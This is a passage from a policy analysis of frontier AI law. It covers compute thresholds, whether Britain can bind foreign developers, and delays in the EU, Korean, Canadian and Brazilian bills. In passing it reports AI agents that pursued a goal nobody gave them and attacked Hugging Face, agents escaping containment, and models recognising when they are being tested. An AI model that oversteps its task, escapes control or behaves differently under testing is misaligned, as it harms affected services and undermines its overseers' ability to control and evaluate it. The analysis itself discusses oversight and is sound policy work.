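Any rule based on size misses small groups that build on someone else's work. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in their findings. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models that are behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that more legislation might then be needed.

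### Thresholds that officials can change

If any number fixed in a statute will become outdated, legislators can let another body revise it. The Tony Blair Institute's paper recommended this for Britain, with Parliament setting the aims and expert bodies setting the thresholds. Existing laws and bills differ in how far they allow such revision.

- The European Commission must amend its thresholds by delegated act when they need updating to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a rule the Commission makes itself, unless Parliament or the Council objects.
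- California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.
- Under the July FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would have reviewed the figures at least every two years and could only have raised them.
- Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, which would need a joint resolution of Congress.

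If the length of software tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November, it would grow about a hundredfold in the two years between reviews.

More basically, lawmakers have not settled whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models has to rise as developers train larger ones, but one meant to cover dangerous models has to fall, because better methods produce the same dangerous ability with less compute. The FRONTIER Act directed officials to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" and to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. Greater efficiency would usually be a reason to lower the threshold, yet the bill allowed only increases. The sponsors presumably wanted to reassure companies that the law would not spread to smaller firms, but they could have used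 the revenue test for that and let the compute threshold move both ways.

A threshold could also rise automatically as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would add about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, a steady number for a regulator to handle. But a developer could not be sure whether the rule covered its model without knowing how much compute its rivals had used, which they mostly keep secret. The rule would also stop covering older models whenever somebody trained a much bigger one, although the older models would be no safer.

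### A new name for an old definition

Trump's renaming order of September 2026 did not change the federal definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. § 9401, which Biden's order and the July FRONTIER Act had both used. A hiring tool that met the definition in August still meets it, and frontier models still have no separate status.

The definition may need updating because it covers systems that work towards "a given set of human-defined objectives", a phrase Congress adopted before AI agents were common. OpenAI's agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them when they attacked Hugging Face. A company would have a weak argument that they were therefore not AI, since the same systems also carry out tasks that people set. California avoids the question by defining AI to include systems with "explicit or implicit objectives".

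Narrowing the federal definition to highly capable systems would be a worse mistake than leaving it alone. The change would also narrow the scope of every law that refers to section 9401, including any that deal with ordinary software. If Congress wants a legal class for frontier models, it should add a separate term and keep the existing definition.

### The design most likely to last

The EU's combination of a compute threshold and designation by the Commission is the best of those now in force. Its threshold has aged about as badly as any other, but the Commission could still have designated a model like DeepSeek-V3, while officials in California could only have asked the legislature for a new law. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute works best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, with closer tests used to decide on safeguards, and later experience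 with efficient models supports their argument.

Two changes would make the design stronger. The compute threshold for notifying a regulator could be low, since a short form takes little work, while the more demanding duties would depend on tests of capability. Duties to contain agents and report their escapes should apply to the company and cover every model it trains or runs. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute went into the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Under a law based only on compute, a regulator would have to determine that amount before it knew whether the company had to file a report.

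Designation gives officials more discretion and developers less certainty. California's approach leaves officials less discretion and developers more certainty, which is reasonable for a law that mostly requires disclosure. It would suit a law that can block models much less well. Designation also requires people who can test a model and defend the result in court, and the EU had few of them when enforcement began. If the AI Office cannot assess a dangerous model below the 10²⁵ compute threshold soon after one appears, the EU's law will in practice rely on that threshold alone.

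## Can one country legislate for models built elsewhere?

A British law on frontier AI would have to bind companies based mostly in the United States and China. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that such a law was "not something any one country could pass". Constantin reports that he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, because Britain might then have "lost access to the frontier models" (*UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, 2026).

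A day earlier Blaise Metreweli, head of the intelligence service MI6, had proposed that independent evaluation become an established requirement of advanced AI development, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She may have meant an international norm, but she and Reynolds were discussing much the same measure.

### Reynolds's premises and Byrne's reply

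South Korea has passed its own law on frontier AI, so Reynolds is wrong if taken literally. He presumably meant that one country could not make such a law work. That argument holds only if developers would rather withhold their models than comply, and if Britain would lose more from missing those models than it would gain in safety. Officials also fear, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

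Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as it does for other imports. Japanese cars sold in Britain have to meet British safety standards, and British inspectors visit foreign factories that make medicines for British patients.

This reply works for products on sale, but less well for what happens inside a laboratory. Byrne's own committee wrote that most of the firms behind the most advanced models were outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach". The committee also wants controls on models that companies use only internally, and if a company never offers a model in Britain, there is no sale for Parliament to regulate. Parliament could partly solve this by copying the medicines rule and requiring any developer that wants to sell a model in Britain to show how it contains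 the models it is still testing. Google DeepMind is an exception, because its headquarters are in London and its staff there are already subject to British law.

### How European and Korean law reach foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps the technical documentation and answers the AI Office's questions, so officials have someone within reach of European courts. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale without the help of an American court.

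South Korea's Act also covers foreign systems, and it requires foreign companies above a certain size to appoint a domestic agent. This applies, for example, to companies that average a million Korean users a day or have total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $670 million). The agent files the safety results that Article 32 requires, and the law treats the agent's breaches as the company's own.

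A law can apply to foreign developers without making them comply. When EU enforcement began in August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 of the required training-data summaries and judged that 20 more were missing. Some developers therefore seem to have stayed in Europe without fully complying, a possibility Reynolds leaves out by presenting only a choice between obeying and leaving.

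### What companies have withheld from Europe

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* is the most thorough test of whether developers withhold models, and the source of Smith's figures on late or withheld releases (7 per cent in Britain, 11 per cent in the EU). It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

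The table lists some of the best-known cases since 2023, including one product from Apple, which the study does not cover.

| Product | What happened | Law blamed | Length | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Withdrawn in Italy in March 2023 after a regulator's order | Data protection | Four weeks | Signed |
| Bard (Google) | Reached the EU in July 2023, after a March launch in the US and UK | Data protection | 114 days | Signed |
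| Claude 3 Opus, web app (Anthropic) | Reached the EU in May 2024, after a March launch in the US | None named | 71 days | Signed |
| Meta AI assistant | EU launch paused in June 2024; arrived in March 2025 | Data protection | Nine months | Refused |
| Llama models that read images (Meta) | Licences from September 2024 exclude companies based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation, mainly data protection | Open-ended | Refused |
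| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | Reached the EU in March 2025, after an October launch in the US | Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms | Five months | Not a signatory in 2025 |
| Sora (OpenAI) | Reached the EU and UK in February 2025, after a December launch in the US | None named | 81 days | Signed |

Reynolds is right that regulation can delay AI products. GovAI tentatively names it as the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases it found. But the cause was usually data protection law, especially where developers had trained on personal data, and there was no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any products. Britain has broadly similar data protection law and fewer delays. GovAI thinks the EU had more because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. So a British duty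 might cause little delay if it is clear, but even one with modest aims could cause considerable delay if it is vague.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed the Code of Practice after these delays, according to CFG, a Brussels think tank. Meta refused, and also withheld or delayed a larger share of its releases than the others, about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

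The study doesn't show what happens when a frontier AI law has enforceable penalties. When GovAI stopped collecting data, the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. In the first five months of 2026, though, no publicly released model was delayed in the EU or Britain.

### Whether Britain is large enough

The EU has about 450 million people, which gives companies a strong reason to accept its rules. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes the "Brussels Effect", in which firms adopt EU rules to keep access to its market and sometimes apply them elsewhere. Britain has about 70 million people, and Ritchie and colleagues warn that some companies might leave if it imposed requirements they did not already meet.

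Companies sometimes carry out threats to withdraw a service from a country. After Canada passed a law requiring large platforms to pay for news, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023. Google had also threatened to remove news but agreed to pay about C$100 million a year instead. However, news was a small part of Meta's business, while an AI developer that withdrew its model would be giving up the product it sells.

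If a developer earns £400 million a year in Britain, and a duty to report incidents and allow tests costs it £4 million, leaving would cost a hundred times as much as complying. The company might still leave if it feared that the tests would expose its methods, or that dozens of countries would each demand their own version. Ritchie and colleagues therefore suggest aligning British duties with the EU's and with commitments companies have already made. A company could then send the British government a report it had already written for the EU, at very little extra cost.

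### AISI lost early access without a law

In early September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would now review frontier AI. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American officials had tested them.

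The White House wanted a US review of models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them "because they're American companies", a senior US official said (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners saw them. It had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan told Parliament that the government had been working to retain this access to the models.

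The episode badly weakens the claim that avoiding legislation protects AISI's access, since Britain had no frontier AI law that could have provoked anyone. But a statute might not have helped either. If British law had required AISI to test a model before its release anywhere, Anthropic would have had to disobey either the British or the American government, and it would almost certainly have obeyed the American one. A rule that applied only to release in Britain would have avoided the conflict but delayed the British launch. Ritchie and colleagues also think the case for caution is stronger if the Trump administration treats foreign rules for American models as overreach.

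### What Britain would lose, and what it would gain

Delaying a model in Britain could hurt the people defending British computer systems, because attackers abroad would still have access to it. Smith gives the example of someone using OpenAI's tools in October 2026 to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70 per cent of websites use. The risk to defenders is the best argument for Reynolds's view of the drawbacks, and it is strongest against a rule that could delay a model for months.

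The hacking campaigns documented so far mostly exploited unpatched software, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet, according to research from the University of Surrey. The research argues that fixing such weaknesses protects a country with limited resources more than training an advanced model would. Much of that work does not need the latest model, so waiting a few weeks for it should be bearable.

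The gain in safety would also be limited. A British rule would do little to stop someone abroad from using a model to attack Britain. It could help AISI learn what a model can do and officials find out when agents escape, so that they can prepare. That benefit justifies a light reporting duty, but probably not a long wait for every new model.

### Models that anyone can download

Market rules work worst for open-weight models. If a developer in China publishes a model's weights, a person in Leeds can download them without buying or subscribing to anything. British authorities could act against a hospital or cloud company that used the model unlawfully, or order a website to remove it, but copies would remain elsewhere. Meta's licence can similarly deter law-abiding European companies from using its model, but a criminal will ignore it.

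Byrne's committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more such models, and expects them to spread through the economy because they are cheap. Narayan told his audience at Imperial College that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island". He is right, but no country, including the developer's own, can recall a model once it is published, so a rule has to apply before publication to be useful.

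A large market may have some influence over developers abroad. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) describes a future in which open-source developers adopt more or less responsible release practices to protect their reputation and market access, and Europe uses its trade power to shape those practices. This assumes that the developers want European customers. A laboratory that gives its model away to win influence, or that has state backing, has less reason to care about access to the European market.

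### The country where the developers are

US courts can order an American developer to stop a test or hand over records, and US officials can control exports, so the United States doesn't need to threaten to close its market. By July 2026, the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). GovAI found that American export controls had made Anthropic pull Fable, a widely available model, and the restricted version of Mythos. It concluded that US national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

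Britain could therefore lose access to the models even if it passes no law. Reynolds is right that Britain depends on other countries, but that is also a reason to write some rights of access into an agreement with the United States. Otherwise, even if a friendly administration restores access within weeks, a less friendly one can withdraw it again.

### The G20, and the talks between Washington and Beijing

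The British government is instead seeking agreement through the G20, whose presidency it holds in 2027. Both the United States and China are members, which makes it a sensible forum for the Manchester Compact that Burnham wants. But the G20 normally works by consensus, and its declarations do not bind members. Byrne's committee is gathering evidence on a more ambitious global convention on AI safety and security. A convention could bind the countries that ratified it, though each would still need domestic law to bind its companies.

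*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Henna Virkkunen has promised to keep seeking an agreement despite American resistance, and to enforce the EU's own rules in the meantime.

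The United States and China could settle more between themselves than the rest of the G20 could. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", wording close to what it has used since 2023, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

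Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The agreement concerns weapons and command, so even if both sides keep to it, it would not give a British tester access to a commercial model.

### Evidence from middle-sized markets

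South Korea will be a better test of Reynolds's argument than the EU, because its economy is about half the size of Britain's. The ministry's grace period lasts until at least January 2027. If the ministry then orders a foreign developer to correct a breach of Article 32, and the developer obeys and keeps launching its models in South Korea on the same day as in the United States, Byrne's position will look much stronger. A fine alone would prove little, because the maximum is so small. Japan's proposed penalties would be a harder test if the Diet enacts them.

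Researchers could also repeat GovAI's count for models released since August 2026, separating delays that developers blame on the AI Act from those they blame on data protection. The clearest evidence for Reynolds's view would be a developer selling a model in the EU under similar duties but keeping it out of Korea or Japan for months and citing the safety law. Market size would then be the most likely explanation for the difference.

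## How long it takes to turn a statement into a law

South Korea can test Reynolds's argument only because it already has a law to enforce. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 with the European Union, Japan, Britain, the United States, Canada and Brazil. Three years later, three of these seven governments have passed a national AI law, and only the EU and South Korea impose duties on the developers of the most capable models.

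### The dates

| | First official claim of a new stage | Bill introduced | Passed | In force | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | September 2023 | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 | August 2026 (requests for information) |
| South Korea | November 2023 | May 2024, the first of several bills later merged | December 2024 | January 2026 | None yet |
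| Japan | March 2023 | February 2025 | May 2025 | September 2025, in full | The Act has no penalties |
| UK | October 2023 | No government bill | – | – | – |
| US | October 2023 | Several, including the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 | None | – | – |
| Canada | November 2023 | June 2022 | Lapsed in January 2025 | – | – |
| Brazil | November 2023 | May 2023 | Senate only, December 2024 | – | – |

The dates in the first column are the least exact, because officials had called AI transformative for years and people could reasonably disagree about which speech first treated advanced AI as something new. The table uses the date of the Bletchley Declaration for South Korea and Brazil, and the date of a ruling-party document for Japan.

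For the three that passed a law, the intervals in calendar months are as follows.

| | Bill to passage | Passage to duties | Claim to duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 37 | 15 | 23 |
| South Korea | 7 | 13 | 26 |
| Japan | 3 | 4 | 30 |

Laws take longer to follow a claim than the last column's average of about two years, because that average leaves out Britain and the United States. Both have gone 38 months without a statute, longer than any of the three that passed one took. The EU's bill was also already 29 months old when Ursula von der Leyen made her claim, so her speech cannot have started the process.

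Seven cases are too few to give a success rate. Even if they were a random sample, three laws out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16 to 75 per cent. Japan's parliament passed its AI law in three months, so passing one doesn't have to take years. But the Act only calls for businesses to cooperate, and a law with such light demands is presumably easier to pass.

### Canada's bill, and what replaced it

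Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The bill combined a new consumer privacy law, a tribunal for privacy cases and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which set duties for "high-impact" systems. According to Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*, AIDA surprised many people, and the government had not consulted significantly on it beforehand. The Logic's *Champagne seeks to bring generative tools, social media algorithms* reports that industry and civil society found AIDA too vague.

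The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology received the bill in April 2023 and began work on it that September. In November François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), sent the committee amendments that would extend AIDA to general-purpose systems. "We are at a turning point in the history of AI," he wrote, and he called it "pivotal that we pass AIDA now".

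Under the amendments, a company would have had to assess the foreseeable harms of a general-purpose system before first offering it in Canada. It would also have had to take measures against those harms, test whether the measures worked, and have a qualified third party check its compliance. California and New York still don't require an outside check. AIDA defined these systems by their breadth of use rather than their training compute, so better training methods would not have made the definition outdated. But it had no separate class for the most capable models, so a small firm's chatbot could have faced the same basic duties as GPT-4.

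The amendments also covered near misses, in which luck or outside intervention prevented a high-impact system from doing serious harm. The organisation running the system would have had to stop using it until it was fixed and report the incident to a new AI commissioner. However, AIDA's duties began only when a company put a system on the market or into use, so they would probably not have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

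The committee was still going through C-27 clause by clause when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025, according to Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform*. Justin Trudeau, who was resigning as prime minister, had asked the governor general to prorogue Parliament. Blakes' *Digital Policy Issues Face Uncertain Future After Prorogation of Parliament* (2025) explains that prorogation ends every pending bill, and that a government must restart the three readings in each house to bring one back. C-27 had been before Parliament for 31 months, including 13 after Champagne's warning about delay.

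Mark Carney's government has not revived AIDA. Its five-year plan, published on 4 June 2026, announces no general AI statute, according to Fasken's *Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026). The plan, the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, promises privacy and online safety laws and aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034. It also reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

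Max Jarvie, a technology lawyer, thinks Canada's "legislative gap" has been "deliberately chosen" to keep the country at the forefront of AI development. Mach (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*, also quotes Ariel Laver of Fasken, who has heard the industry complain that the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) might have been stricter than the EU's AI Act. Laver thinks a "middle power" would struggle to keep AI companies if it had the toughest rules.

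Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, followed six days after the strategy and covers AI chatbots as well as social media. The Government of Canada (2026) argued that existing laws respond to harm after it happens, while very little requires online services to prevent it. That is also a good argument for rules on frontier models, but C-34 contains none. The bill was awaiting second reading in July, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026).

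The government also wants a new Digital Safety Commission to enforce C-34 and oversee privacy in the private sector. It could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its global revenue, according to *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (Nichols, 2026). Evan Solomon, the AI minister, has spoken of "billions of dollars in fines", which only companies with revenue in the tens of billions could face.

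For frontier AI, Canada is relying on money and diplomacy. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute received C$50 million under the strategy, and that Canada and Germany will invest up to C$300 million in safe AI developed by LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's non-profit. Carney has called for a global "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board that the G20 set up in 2009. The Financial Stability Board makes recommendations on financial regulation but cannot bind its members. In November Canada joined an international declaration on AI safety. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* (2026) reports that the declaration also lacks "teeth".

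### Brazil's bill after the Senate vote

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced Bill 2338 in May 2023, and the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. The Senate's text would ban a few uses of AI, set duties for high-risk systems, and require developers of general-purpose systems to test them and manage foreseeable risks. The bill then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, where it has now been for longer than it was in the Senate.

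On 9 June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, postponed the vote. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports that deputies were still drafting their version and that Motta wanted talks with the Senate first. Such talks are practical because a bill that the Chamber amends has to go back to the Senate. Two weeks later, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate, narrower bill on consumers' rights. It covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

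Brazil's Bill 2338 was still in the Chamber on 5 November, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). The bill would make AI developers pay copyright owners. A copyright dispute helped delay Britain's bill, but there is no firm evidence that copyright has held up Brazil's.

A new Brazilian Congress takes office in February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, bills from the Senate survive the change, so Bill 2338 is less likely to lapse than C-27 was. But the Chamber can still delay it indefinitely.

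### What an 18-month delay could mean

Passing a law is only part of the delay. Most of the SAFE AI draft in the US Congress would take effect 18 months after enactment, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, then over a delay of *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

By METR's latest estimate, the length of the tasks models can complete, measured in human working time, doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double five times during the 18-month delay before most of the duties began, from 27 hours today to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

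This assumes the pace stays the same for 18 months, and the result depends heavily on that pace. The table shows the growth factor for three delays and three doubling times.

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 13 months (South Korea's gap between passage and duties) | 12 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| 18 months | 32 | 14 | 4.8 |

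None of these figures measures risk. A model that can complete tasks 32 times as long is not 32 times as dangerous, and METR's figure comes mostly from software tasks. Risk might rise very little if defences improve equally fast, or it might jump after a single doubling in task length if that enables a model to break into a well-defended network alone.

Regulators also need some of the delay to prepare. CAISI would have to write SAFE's standards and hire evaluators, and the EU's AI Office still had too few evaluators when enforcement began. Cutting the delay to six months would not by itself give CAISI the staff it needs.

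### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can easily change the course of a new technology but does not yet know which effects it will want to avoid. By the time it knows, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Los Angeles, for example, had already spread out along its roads by the time scientists traced its smog to car exhaust in the 1950s.

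In 2024 British ministers said they would wait for understanding of the risks to mature, which reflects the first half of the dilemma. Canada's Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry made the opposite point when he wrote that once AI "permeates our society, it will be difficult to change expectations".

The best case for acting early is that legislation takes years, so a government that waits for clear evidence won't have a law until years after the evidence arrives. Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson made this argument in February 2024 in *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They wrote that information about AI would always be incomplete, and that the government's conditions for legislating were too broad to give it a clear target. They asked for a timetable with deadlines. Nearly three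 years later, Britain still has no timetable or bill.

Governments can also get into the habit of waiting. Ritchie and colleagues describe a House of Commons committee that called for careful scrutiny of AI in October 2016 but thought further study should come before regulation. Ten years later, ministers still give much the same reason for delay.

The best argument for waiting is that the EU's and Canada's original bills had no separate rules for general-purpose models. If either legislature had passed its bill by the summer of 2022, its new law would have left out the technology that was being widely discussed by Christmas. Legislatures can amend laws, but laws also become entrenched, because companies that have spent money on complying may defend the rules to keep out new competitors.

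But those drafts are also a reason to start early. When ChatGPT appeared, the EU and Canada each had a bill they could amend, and Britain did not. The safest course may be to begin a bill early and leave its most technical parts open for as long as possible.

Collingridge advised favoring decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse. A duty to report escaped agents passes that test easily, because if the reports prove useless, the legislature can repeal the duty and companies will have lost little. Licensing is harder to justify because, although a legislature can repeal it too, people may never find out which useful models it kept off the market. Publishing a dangerous open-weight model fails the test completely, because nobody can recall it. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to hold back some rules, but a poor reason to delay reporting duties.

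### Remedies for slow legislation

A legislature can delegate the details to ministers or regulators. Proposed amendments to Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) listed seven classes of high-impact use in a schedule, which the cabinet could have changed by regulation after considering how severe and widespread the harm was and whether other laws already dealt with it. This design is sensible, but AIDA left so much to regulations, including how to assess harms and who could check compliance, that several of its duties would have meant little until officials had written those regulations. Delegation also fails if officials do nothing. The US Commerce Department, for example, never replaced Biden's temporary compute threshold.

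Whittlestone and colleagues suggested using existing or secondary legislation where the need was already clear, and cited Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. Biden's action was quick, but when a minister can use a power alone, their successor can stop using it.

A review on a fixed date, even an annual one, can come too late at the pace METR currently measures. A review would help more if certain events could trigger it, such as a serious escape or a model solving every task in an official test.

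Emergency orders are the quickest remedy, and SAFE would allow them almost at once. But for the first 18 months, the commerce secretary would have few official standards to judge a model by, and little inside information beyond what companies volunteered. Limiting each order to a short period and requiring a court's approval to extend it would reduce the danger of abuse. SAFE would also work better if its reporting duties started at the same time as the emergency power.

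A statute could also make its duties begin when a model reaches a stated capability, whatever the date. For example, a duty to secure a model's weights might start once any model had broken into a simulated company network unaided. Legislators could then act before they were sure the danger was real, since the duty would impose no burden if the capability never appeared. But the duty would also never begin if testing missed the capability. Somebody has to run the test honestly on the best models, including unreleased ones, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

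It is probably best to combine a capability trigger with a date, so that the duty starts when a model passes the test or after 18 months, whichever comes first. In the example, results on AISI's simulated networks would already have met the trigger, so the duty would start at once.

### Why some claims led to laws

Already having a bill in parliament seems to help, but it did not guarantee a law. The EU, South Korea, Canada and Brazil all had AI bills in their parliaments when they signed the Bletchley Declaration. The EU passed its bill, Canada's lapsed, and Brazil's is still pending. South Korea's also lapsed when its Assembly's term ended in May 2024, but the next Assembly introduced new bills within days and passed a merged version that December.

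Elections have both helped and hindered AI rules. The European elections of June 2024 gave EU negotiators a deadline. A British election produced the promise of a law, and a US election led to the end of Biden's reporting duty. A bill can also survive political upheaval. South Korea's Assembly passed the Basic Act twelve days after it had impeached the president. Canada's bill lapsed eleven days after the Act passed.

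A parliamentary majority does not guarantee that a government will turn its statements about AI into law. In the UK, Labour won the 2024 election by a landslide but has introduced no AI bill, while Japan's government passed the AI Promotion Act without a majority in the lower house.

Industry consent makes a law easier to pass. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 after much of the industry had opposed it, then signed SB 53, a lighter law that Anthropic had endorsed. But the EU passed its rules over the objections of many companies, after a compromise. Canada's case is hard to interpret because AIDA had critics on both sides, and a shorter bill might have passed in time whatever the industry thought. Champagne had tied AIDA to a large privacy reform, and Peter Kyle later tied Britain's frontier bill to copyright. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a government that wants to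 pass a frontier bill quickly should keep it separate from other issues.

The effect of incidents is the hardest to judge. The EU, South Korea and Japan passed their laws before the escapes of summer 2026. Since then, the White House has obtained its accord, members of Congress have written stricter bills and Japan has outlined penalties, but none of the seven has passed a new national statute on frontier AI. Five months is too short to conclude that incidents don't lead to laws. Japan's bill may be the first real test, though its ministers were also responding to companies' refusal to answer their questions.
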